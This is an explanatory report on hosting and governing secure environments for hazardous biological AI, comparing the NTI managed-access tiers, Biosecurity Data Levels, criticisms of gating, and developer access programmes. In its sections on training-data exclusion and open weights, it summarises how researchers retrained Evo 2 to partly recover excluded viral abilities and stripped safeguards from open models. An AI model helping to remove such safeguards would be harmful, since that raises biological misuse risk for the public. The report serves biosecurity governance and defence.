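# Who should host and govern secure environments for hazardous biological AI

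## What these environments are and what a host has to decide

A secure environment for biological AI, sometimes called an enclave, is a controlled computing system in which approved researchers can use a model or dataset without being able to take it away. Biosecurity researchers have proposed such environments for hazardous biological AI, a narrow class of material that could be misused to help cause a pandemic or a similar catastrophe. The class covers models, training data, and general AI systems with their biology safeguards relaxed. Every environment needs a host, the organisation that runs it and is accountable for it. There is no settled answer on who should host these environments or who should write the rules for hosts.

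### ESM3 and Evo 2

A biological AI model learns from protein or genome sequences in much the way a chatbot learns from text. The company EvolutionaryScale built ESM3, a model for proteins. During training, its developers hid parts of each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and recorded function, and the model learned to predict them. A user can therefore specify a few features and ask for a protein that has them. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the largest version has 98 billion parameters, and that two rounds of laboratory tests, with 96 designs in each, led to a bright fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of its closest known relative.

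Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California and its partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the model was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs from every domain of life and can process up to a million at a time. Evo 2 scores how natural a sequence looks. Mutations that sharply lower the score often damage the organism, so the model can help sort harmful variants of a gene such as BRCA1, which is linked to breast cancer, from harmless ones. It can also generate new DNA as long as a small bacterial genome, though a sequence that looks natural may not work in a cell.

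### Why gate such models, and how

AI tools that help vaccine developers can also help attackers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, gives the example of tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Someone trying to make a worse variant would want those predictions too. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse such a person, but that option is largely missing for biological models, so control has to come from outside the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that protein and genome models work on sequences, have no information about the user's intent, and cannot refuse requests.

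How much control is possible depends on what the developer releases. Carter and Butchello distinguish between a model's code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Code alone lets other scientists judge the method. Code plus data lets anyone with enough computing power build an equivalent model. Anyone who downloads the weights and code gets the full capability at once and can retrain the model, remove its guardrails and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. The alternative is API access, where users send queries to the host's computers and receive only the answers. The host can then log queries, limit how fast users send them or cut users off.

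An API also has drawbacks for honest users, who cannot look inside the model or adapt it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that vaccine researchers working on mpox wanted to use the API of AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. The developers had planned to block work on certain viral sequences, and the researchers waited several weeks for an exception.

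A trusted research environment, or TRE, offers more room than an API while still keeping the material in one place. The design comes from health research, where OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States use it for patient records. Researchers bring their code to the data, run it there, and leave with results that someone has checked. Most TREs organise their controls under a scheme called the Five Safes, which Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, carry over to biology:

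- *Safe people*: the host verifies each user's identity, and users and their institutions sign binding agreements.
- *Safe projects*: the host admits work with a public-interest aim and turns away work that is malicious or unduly dangerous.
- *Safe data*: staff sort the data by hazard and load only what the project needs, in summary form where that will do.
- *Safe settings*: the work runs on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection and with tight control over what software users install.
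- *Safe outputs*: a reviewer inspects results before they leave.

Health-data environments would need changes to handle hazardous biological AI. Biosecurity reviewers have to judge whether a sequence or protocol is dangerous, which takes different expertise from checking whether a table could identify a patient and leaves more room for error. A model trained inside the environment can also carry hazardous knowledge out, so Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data. They concede that existing TREs have proved themselves on work other than large-scale AI training, which may need special computing clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company. They also describe durably hiding sensitive data during research, even from system administrators, as an unsolved problem that may prove impossible. For now, both users and everyone else have to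 trust the host's staff.

### Whether leaving out viral data is enough

Some developers have tried a simpler safeguard, leaving the worrying data out of training before they release the model. If that worked completely, nobody would need to host a secure environment.

In the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) report removing 10.6 million sequences from the training data for ESM3-open, the downloadable version of the model with 1.4 billion parameters. These were mostly viral proteins and proteins from organisms on the US list of dangerous agents and toxins. They then compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size and training budget trained on the full data. One test measured how well each model ranked the effects of single mutations, on a scale where 0 means no relation to laboratory measurements and 1 means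 perfect agreement. Removing the sequences lowered the score on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a generic table of amino-acid substitutions, and the score on other proteins from 0.46 to 0.45.

The result is clear, with two qualifications. First, filtering lowered accuracy at predicting viral protein structures only from 0.60 to 0.56 on a standard score, so it hurt that skill much less than it hurt predictions about viral mutations. Second, the unfiltered model was already mediocre at viral mutations and did worse than an older statistical method that uses no deep learning, so a determined user could have found the lost ability elsewhere.

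Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues found that the model predicted these genomes poorly and that its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. When prompted to generate these viral genomes, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

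But because the weights are public, others can continue training the model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained it on the kind of data its developers had excluded. Evo 2 became better at predicting human-infecting viruses it had not seen, and it gained some ability to pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. That second gain was small, with a score of 0.6 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A score that low would be a poor guide, and the test measured prediction, not the ability to design a virus. The experiment shows that the exclusion can be partly reversed once the weights are public. Chan and colleagues cite a comparable weakness in ESM3, which testers induced to reconstruct known hazardous proteins despite the filtering.

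Two policies follow from this, and the second could reduce the need for the first. One is to keep the weights of the most capable models in a secure environment. The other is to guard the data that would restore the missing ability. Bloomfield and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Evo 2 experiment, recommend this for newly created pathogen data, which they would sort into five Biosecurity Data Levels. They argue that controlling such data well would make open release of models less worrying, on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what viral mutations do matter more than raw sequences, most of which are already public. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if this proved to be the general pattern. A host might therefore guard models, data or both.

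### How much the models help so far

Chan and colleagues noted in September 2026 that nobody had published an end-to-end AI design of a new human pathogen with laboratory confirmation. In the nearest result they describe, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria rather than people, and 16 of the genomes worked.

Most of the direct evidence on human users concerns chatbots. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to virus work, though they progressed somewhat further through the tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI now helps more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work, but they also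 report a later analysis that considers the laboratory barrier overstated. The trial's models are more than a year old. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle risky biology requests, notes that such studies are expensive and ethically constrained, so better evidence will come slowly.

None of these trials measures how much a specialised model helps a trained virologist, which is the case that matters most for a secure environment. The argument for gating is currently precautionary. It rests more on the trend in capabilities and the fact that released weights cannot be recalled than on demonstrated harm.

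### What is gated in late 2026

General AI models are relevant here because their developers already restrict access to their biological knowledge. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists the default safeguards as of April. For example, Anthropic screens content in real time and restricts high-risk uses, and Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. Such safeguards also block legitimate scientists, so a developer may relax them for vetted users, as OpenAI does through its access programmes. The developer then controls access to hazardous capabilities through a setting on the user's account rather than through a separate model. Developers of open-weight chatbots can't control access this way because users can train the refusals away.

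Whether a specialised model is gated or open depends more on its developer's choice than on its risk. The Arc Institute has released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, users can also download the weights of the small filtered version after logging in and accepting a non-commercial licence. Anyone can query AlphaFold3, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can obtain its weights. A few research teams restrict access for security alone. Microsoft, for example, worked with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS to set up tiered access to tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences could evade the screening of DNA orders.

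These are exceptions. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, which examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and it found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how hard it was to obtain. The survey counts releases only up to 2024, so the share may have changed. A secure environment can do little about tools that people have already downloaded, so it is best suited to models and data that do not yet exist or that developers have so far held back.

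### Five jobs called hosting

People often use "hosting" such a model to mean several jobs at once. There are five, each with its own decisions.

| Job | What its holder decides |
|---|---|
| Owning the model | Whether to build it, whether to publish the weights, whom to license |
| Running the computers | Where the weights sit, which staff can touch them, what the system logs |
| Deciding who gets in | Which people and projects to admit, and how quickly |
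| Setting the rules | What counts as hazardous, what checks apply, what may leave, how to appeal |
| Auditing | Whether the other four holders did what the rules require |

An organisation that does the second job is the host, though it may do other jobs too. In the mpox episode, Google DeepMind owned AlphaFold3, ran the computers, had planned the block on viral sequences and controlled the exception to it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose dividing the work among several bodies for US pathogen data. An independent board would write the rules, a public or private body would run the TRE with money from Congress, institutional or regional committees would review how each laboratory classifies its data, and a separate body would hear appeals.

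In a hypothetical case, five organizations divide the responsibilities. A university team builds a model that predicts which changes let an influenza virus escape current vaccines. The university owns the model but has no security staff, so a national laboratory stores the weights and runs the environment. An access committee at a scientific academy reviews applications, a government board writes the rules, and an outside firm inspects the logs twice a year. A vaccine researcher applies, and the committee admits her for one project. When she tries to export a set of predicted variants, the laboratory's reviewer blocks the export because the board's rules forbid it. She complains to the board, since the laboratory only applied its rule. If the firm finds that the laboratory let other users export such files, it reports this to the board, and the university can withdraw its model.

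Even in this arrangement, the laboratory has more power than the table suggests. It can lock out a user the committee has approved, and the auditors see only the logs it keeps.

Four main kinds of organisation could host a secure environment. Model developers could keep their models on computers they own or rent and give outside researchers access. Government agencies and national laboratories, the state-funded research centres that often run supercomputers, could hold models and data as a public service. Nonprofits and academic consortia could run a shared environment for many developers and universities. International bodies, such as the World Health Organization or a new institution, could run a shared environment under terms their member states agree on.

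## What the published managed-access frameworks ask of a host

Two proposals from early 2026 set out what any kind of host organisation would have to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) framework covers finished models, and the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) proposal covers new pathogen data that future models could be trained on. Both use managed access, which limits the material to validated users and checks them more strictly as the risk rises.

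### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello began with six case studies of organisations that had restricted access to biological tools or data, or were considering it. They then interviewed 15 more people and took comments on a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. The framework is therefore based on expert judgement and practical experience, and the project did not test whether the checks would stop a malicious applicant. Carter and Butchello call their guidance non-prescriptive and expect the details to change. They accept that admission will ultimately depend on the decision-maker's good-faith judgement.

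The framework sorts models into four risk levels. What a user must show depends on the model's level and on whether she wants the full model or only API access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
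| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, but is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

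From level 2 upwards, API users go through the checks that apply to the full model at the level below. The checks are lighter because the host keeps control when the weights stay on its own machines.

To place a model, its developer first assesses how much it could help with misuse, using a list of scenarios for eight types of tool. The list comes from a risk index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. Three features can then move the model higher: new experimental data in its training or validation, designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, and an ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but recognise that many developers have no access to them.

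Two careful developers could assign Evo 2 to different levels. It closely resembles the example for level 2, but Carter and Butchello suggest a higher level for models whose novel designs have succeeded in the laboratory, and some of the bacterial-virus genomes that researchers designed with Evo models worked. The Arc Institute has made Evo 2's weights public, but even at level 2 the framework would require a check on anyone downloading them.

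### One request, step by step

Suppose a university virologist applies for API access to a level 4 model that predicts how mutations change a dangerous virus, and later applies for the weights. Carter and Butchello assign the checks to the developer or to the platform that hosts the model, so the host must do them for both requests unless the developer does.

| What the host must establish | For the API | For the weights | How the host can check |
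|---|---|---|---|
| Her contact details are real | Yes | Yes | Automated test of an email address or phone number |
| She belongs to a relevant institution | Yes | Yes | University email address, or the institution's website if it is unfamiliar |
| She is the person she claims to be | Yes | Yes | Phone or video call, or government identification |
| She is an active scientist | Yes | Yes | Publications, a researcher ID or conference records |
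| She has trained in preventing misuse | Yes, if a course exists | Yes, if a course exists | Record of completion |
| Her project is genuine and requires the model | No | Yes | Grant papers, evidence of university oversight, or a colleague who knows the plans |

The methods in the last column are options, and a host can accept a reasonable explanation when an applicant lacks the usual credentials. The applicant's university is involved only at the final step, when it may have to confirm that it supports or oversees the project.

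Once she has API access, the host can monitor the number and pattern of her queries, screen them for worrying content, and withhold an answer or contact her. Once she receives the weights, the host can no longer monitor how she uses the model. She signs a licence that forbids her to pass the weights on, and the host has to trust her to keep to it. None of the listed checks covers the security of the computer where she will store them. Carter and Butchello mention a secure environment, a protected system where she could work with the weights but not download them. They offer it as one option for enforcing the licence and do not require it even at level 4.

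Companies that make DNA to order already ask for more. For their riskiest orders, they often want a signature from the institution's biosafety officer and documents proving that the institution is legitimate. Carter and Butchello argue that lighter checks are justified for software because a model supplies no physical material, but that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight.

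The checks also establish identity better than intent. *BioTIER* notes that nobody has yet deployed user verification systematically for AI biosecurity, and warns of shared credentials, spoofed identities and the difficulty of verifying intent. A scientist with a university post and a grant could pass every test in the table and still intend harm. An honest applicant from a new or poorly funded institution, particularly in the Global South, may struggle to produce the expected evidence. For this reason, one expert Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a person to review the applicant's information. A host therefore needs staff with the time and knowledge to assess unfamiliar applicants.

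### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues start at an earlier stage, with the data. They rank new pathogen data in five levels by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous skills. Each level adds controls to those required at the levels below it.

| Level | What it covers | Condition for access | Main technical controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | None | Optional monitoring |
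| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, limits on download speed, alerts for unusual use, a record of the user's stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks, alerts shared between institutions |
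| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the use | A TRE, decoy data, checks on typing patterns, real-time risk scores |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Pre-screening | A TRE with records of where data came from, facial recognition, and joint training of detection models across institutions |

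The BDL names resemble the biosafety levels (BSLs) that laboratories use for physical containment, but a BDL-4 dataset need not come from a BSL-4 laboratory. A host therefore has to examine the data itself to set its controls, and cannot rely on where the experiment took place.

The top two levels need a trusted research environment (TRE) because most of the lower-level controls govern data that a researcher can take away. A host can verify her identity and watermark her copy, but editing the data may destroy the watermark. Even an intact watermark helps only after a leak, when someone could already have trained a model on the copy. A TRE avoids this problem because the researcher never receives a copy.

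Some of the controls on this list are not ready, and nobody can yet buy an environment that has all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues, who present the list as an initial proposal, report that alerts for unusual use lack good baselines, so they may flag honest researchers. Identifying users by how they type requires months of usage data from each person. Decoy data, which triggers an alarm when opened, must not end up in real research. Joint training lets institutions build a shared detection system without pooling their raw data, but they would need compatible computers and agreed rules, so a BDL-4 host could not meet the full specification alone.

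A host would also work to a timetable. Principal investigators would classify their data before collecting it, and the reviewing committee would have to decide by a guaranteed deadline. The calls for deadlines and appeals come from experience at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists find it hard or impossible to challenge a refusal. A new Pathogen Data Board would set the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government grantees.

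The proposal does not apply to data that is already public. Jaime Yassif, an adviser to NTI, argues that removing such data from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health systems that rely on it. She also says researchers have not yet generated most of the data that future biological models will need.

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The article has 12 authors, although Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) attributes it to more than 100 researchers. The larger group had endorsed a broader call to stop the misuse of AI in biology, which does not amount to support for each level or control in the scheme. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data.

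### Where the frameworks differ, and who would host

The two schemes can apply to the same work but set different rules for the host. A laboratory that measures how mutations help a human virus evade immunity would produce BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, and a model trained on that data would probably fall into NTI's level 4. Under NTI's rules, a scientist with a suitable project could receive the model's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data inside the TRE. A host that adopted both schemes would have to follow the stricter rule or lose the protection the TRE was meant to provide.

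The frameworks also differ in legal force. NTI's is voluntary, and the developer judges the risk of its own model. The BDL scheme would be law, though Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the NIH or its equivalents abroad write a first version if legislators move slowly.

Neither proposal chooses a host. Carter and Butchello use "platform" for both the computers and the organisation that governs access to them, which combines two jobs that a host might prefer to separate. They suggest several candidates, including research funders, scientific journals and a new independent body, and note that the vaccine funder CEPI has committed to a platform of its own. They think platforms built around an existing scientific community may suit the riskiest tools, because the host would already know many applicants. Bloomfield and colleagues leave open whether the host should be public or private.

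### The case against gating models now

Many people who build biological models think these proposals are premature. Rivera (2025) makes this case in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation, and concludes that managed access is the wrong control for current tools.

One reason is that nobody has defined the threat well enough. A host needs to know which attacks it is trying to prevent to decide which tools to restrict and whom to turn away. Rivera finds a reasonable shared understanding of such threats for chatbots but very little for biological design tools. Training compute is a poor substitute for such a definition. A US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold3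 used 1.38 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. RFDiffusion, which designs entirely new proteins, used 2.14 × 10²⁰, more than 600 times fewer, and would not have had to be reported. Yet Rivera thinks RFDiffusion's ability could be more hazardous than AlphaFold3's.

Restricting access would also slow research. A laboratory that wants to adapt a model to its own problem needs the weights, and one that wants to combine it with other software needs the code. *Nature* published AlphaFold3 without its code, which even the peer reviewers had not seen. The public version limited users to ten submissions a day and a fixed set of small molecules. Researchers protested in an open letter that outsiders could not properly test the developers' claims and might waste effort rebuilding the model. Others had already built OpenFold, an open copy of the previous AlphaFold. If a restricted model were copied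 in the same way, the restrictions would have delayed honest users while adding little security.

Academic groups build many of these tools and would struggle to afford access controls. They would have to rent servers, build and maintain an API, and vet applicants, usually without extra money or staff. Rivera doubts that they are equipped to judge which applicants deserve trust. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who sits on academic promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees reward open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to value software at all, and he expects most to give little credit for a managed release. Restricting access to a model may therefore hurt a young researcher's career.

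Some protein designers argue that a design is harmless until someone makes it. Most designs fail, so an attacker would have to test many of them in a laboratory. On this view, controls belong at the companies that make DNA. Rivera accepts that such testing is a barrier today but expects better tools to lower it, and thinks catching a threat at the design stage is more effective.

### How the frameworks' supporters can reply

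The British and RAND Europe index only partly answers the complaint about undefined threats. It gives developers a list of capabilities to look for, but Carter and Butchello concede that there is no established way to turn that list into a risk level. The US research institute RAND (2026), announcing a wider biosecurity strategy, argues that some safeguards will take years to build and that waiting for undeniable evidence would leave a dangerous gap. That is a good reason to prepare a secure environment early, but it does not help a host decide which models to put there.

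Restricting a harmless model is also easier to undo than releasing a dangerous one, because a host can open access later but a developer cannot take back a released model. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests in which researchers easily and cheaply removed the safeguards from several openly released models. The argument has limits, because a delay to vaccine research can also be irreversible for people who fall ill in the meantime.

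The NTI framework accommodates scientific progress more than its critics suggest. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, and they want hosts to accept peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access, including access to the full model where necessary. An API can help scientists who lack powerful computers or programming skills, and some APIs let users fine-tune a model with their own data. But the licence for levels 3 and 4 forbids further sharing, so a laboratory that improved such a model would probably be unable to publish its version, which is a serious loss for researchers used to building on each other's work.

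The two sides largely agree about money. Several of the smaller organisations in the NTI case studies struggled with hosting and legal fees, and Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide cheap computing and pay for shared platforms. Rivera wants public computing for academic developers, and supports preparing the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to host riskier tools that may arrive in the near to medium term. The two sides disagree mainly about when to start using managed access and for which models.

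Turner's point about careers still applies, and journals cause a similar problem. One national laboratory team in the case studies kept its epidemic model closed and found very few journals willing to publish the results. A secure environment could remove one obstacle to publication by giving reviewers access, but it would not ensure that promotion committees value the work.

### Would data controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

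Another objection to data controls is that scientists need pathogen data most urgently when a new disease appears. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial to detecting and fighting epidemics. The review also reports doubts that withholding pathogen data would achieve much, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

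In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner applies the BDL scheme to early 2020. Researchers openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks that much of the laboratory data on spike mutations, including how they affected binding to human cells and escape from antibodies, could have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. It would then have been kept inside a TRE while companies were trying to use it.

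The genome is a less extreme case. It would count as BDL-1 under the published definitions because it comes from a virus that infects humans. Scientists could have obtained a copy after an identity check. That check might have taken minutes or days, depending on the host, and even a short delay would have mattered when thousands of laboratories wanted the same file. The burden would have been heavier for experiments on what the virus's mutations did.

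Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw this problem and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The *Science* article suggests that expert panels could grant such exceptions. If a panel had granted one in the first days of January 2020, most of Turner's objection would no longer apply. He doubts that a panel would have acted that early, because nobody yet knew how far the virus would spread, and the necessary committees might not have met. He concludes that the exemption must work quickly, without lengthy deliberation.

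One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that data on a newly detected human virus stayed open unless a panel decided to restrict it. The host could also prepare a release procedure in advance. However, data released during an outbreak would stay public after the outbreak ended. It would include information about a virus recently found to spread among people, which is the kind of information the scheme is most meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues do not specify a trigger or deadline for the exemption, so a future host would need clear instructions on both before it accepted any data.

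### Progress since January 2026

Yassif wrote in February 2026 that NTI would next define a clear set of risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. When NTI launched the framework, it had promised only to explore the possibility of such a platform. By early October, NTI did not appear to have published the tiers or opened a platform, so developers still have to assign risk levels largely by their own judgement.

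Later proposals have made managed access part of broader plans. Three of the nine measures in RAND's August strategy restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one of those three is managed access programmes and platforms for sensitive systems. RAND expects determined, well-funded groups to work around such barriers, so it also wants systems that can connect warning signs from different companies and agencies. A host that did not share its logs would be of limited use to those systems. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, a May 2026 framework paper, uses secure, tiered data sharing as a case study and stresses that biologists also lack well-organised, accurate data. A host that cleaned and standardised its datasets would give researchers a reason to accept the access checks.

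Governments have committed money faster than they have written detailed rules. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will look to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models. The reported plans don't specify which researchers would qualify for access or who would decide.

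## The case for model developers

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each deciding which biologists could use their most capable models with relaxed safeguards. They did so largely on terms they had written themselves, without waiting for governments to settle who qualifies.

Model developers would argue that they should keep hosting their models because they already have the weights, the computers that run them, the software that monitors for misuse and the staff who guard it all. Any other host would have to build or buy the same things. A developer can also tighten or loosen a safeguard for every user within days, while an outside host would have to wait for a new version or learn to alter a model it did not build. Each transfer to another host also creates another copy that could be stolen. If each site holding the weights had a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, and the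 sites failed independently, the chance of at least one loss would be 2% with one site and about 5.9% with three. These numbers are invented, but an extra copy adds some risk however careful the new host is.

The point about copies is strongest for general AI models, because the version for biologists is often the same model that everyone else uses. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, its latest model for biology and drug development, on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. The two differ in which questions they answer and who may use them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations, as the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2. A university consortium that hosted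 either biology version would therefore hold its developer's main product. Few developers would agree to that, and a theft would do damage well beyond biology.

### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI gives biologists access to its models through three overlapping programmes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's ordinary models. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised series on 16 April, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* added sponsored access on 29 May.

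| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind | Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations with a legitimate biology or life-science purpose | Organisations worldwide; laboratories at US universities have a separate academic plan | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller company teams worldwide |
| What OpenAI checks | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission | Mission, intended use, governance and control over users, plus business and compliance checks outside government | Public benefit, technical credibility, biosecurity and security plans |
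| What approval unlocks | Mainline models for approved biology work | Models that refuse fewer advanced biology questions | Use of GPT-Rosalind through an API, with launch support |
| Who pays | The customer, under its service agreement | The customer, at published prices since 5 October; the academic plan includes complimentary seats | OpenAI |
| Partners named | None in the programme's terms | Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute, Thermo Fisher Scientific, Novo Nordisk | Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA, both working on DNA screening |

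The terms for Trusted Access allow work including vaccine development, supervised teaching and regulatory compliance. Customers confirm which safeguards they have against misconduct and insider threats, and they must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend customers at its sole discretion. The terms do not list which answers approved customers can get. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme that gives institutions with service agreements more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons.

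OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to US enterprise customers. In June, its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced access for eligible organisations worldwide, with a managed workspace for those without an enterprise account. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery supports everyday work such as reading papers and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research gives access to the newest model and requires a further review. Both tiers cover internal work only, so an approved company cannot build the model into a product for outside users.

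The Biodefense launch also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and evaluate medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add the model to a protein-engineering platform. The vaccine funder CEPI, which plans its own platform, is also a partner. Some organisations that might host models in future are therefore already customers of a developer that hosts them now.

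Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve these terms. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, notes that OpenAI launched the programme a little over a week after President Trump postponed an order that would have set up government review of powerful models before release. OpenAI told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies.

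### Vetting in place of refusals

Most chatbots limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests. For a model offered to approved biologists, OpenAI instead treats vetted access as the primary safeguard, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, though the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI's widely available models, it runs without automated filters that block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI uses classifiers and, in some cases, specialists to look for signs of misuse. It can then narrow or revoke access, but the user may already have the answer by that point.

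GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how much a host can control by changing only the safeguards. On a test of biorisk knowledge that OpenAI built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, it refused 9.4% of questions, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. It got 78.3% right, compared with Astra's 63.3%. Because the two models have the same weights, most of that difference probably comes from the refusals. These are OpenAI's own results, and the company cautions, according to Infobae, that such tests do not measure the full ability to cause biological harm. The earlier GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8%, so OpenAI has not loosened its safeguards with every release.

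These programmes give the customer more responsibility than the published frameworks would. NTI's checks establish who each user is, whereas OpenAI approves an organisation, which then chooses its own authorised users and must guard against insiders. OpenAI's *Request access* adds a government identity check, but only for the person who submits the application. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or another important decision. The employer would therefore be the first check on a malicious scientist at an approved company, and OpenAI would have to detect her from her queries.

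By the standards of the Five Safes, OpenAI's programme is vetted API access rather than a trusted research environment. OpenAI screens organisations and projects, but it doesn't review the answers before users take them away. That may be acceptable for help with a literature review, but it would not meet the Biosecurity Data Level rules for work on the most hazardous datasets. A developer that wanted to host those datasets would have to build a new environment.

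### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic moved more slowly. In August it still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models, but announced that it was working with the US government on an access programme for its Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to the drug industry, described the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in September (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026). By November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through it. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

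Anthropic also keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them. A drug company may not want another firm storing its unpublished research. To address this, Anthropic proposes running automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own systems. That would protect trade secrets, but an investigator would depend on the customer to preserve the evidence.

Google DeepMind's commitment to trusted access, made through the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, is less specific. Developers can also bring in an outside body to help control access to their tools, as Microsoft has done with IBBIS.

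### Do developers spot misuse and react quickly?

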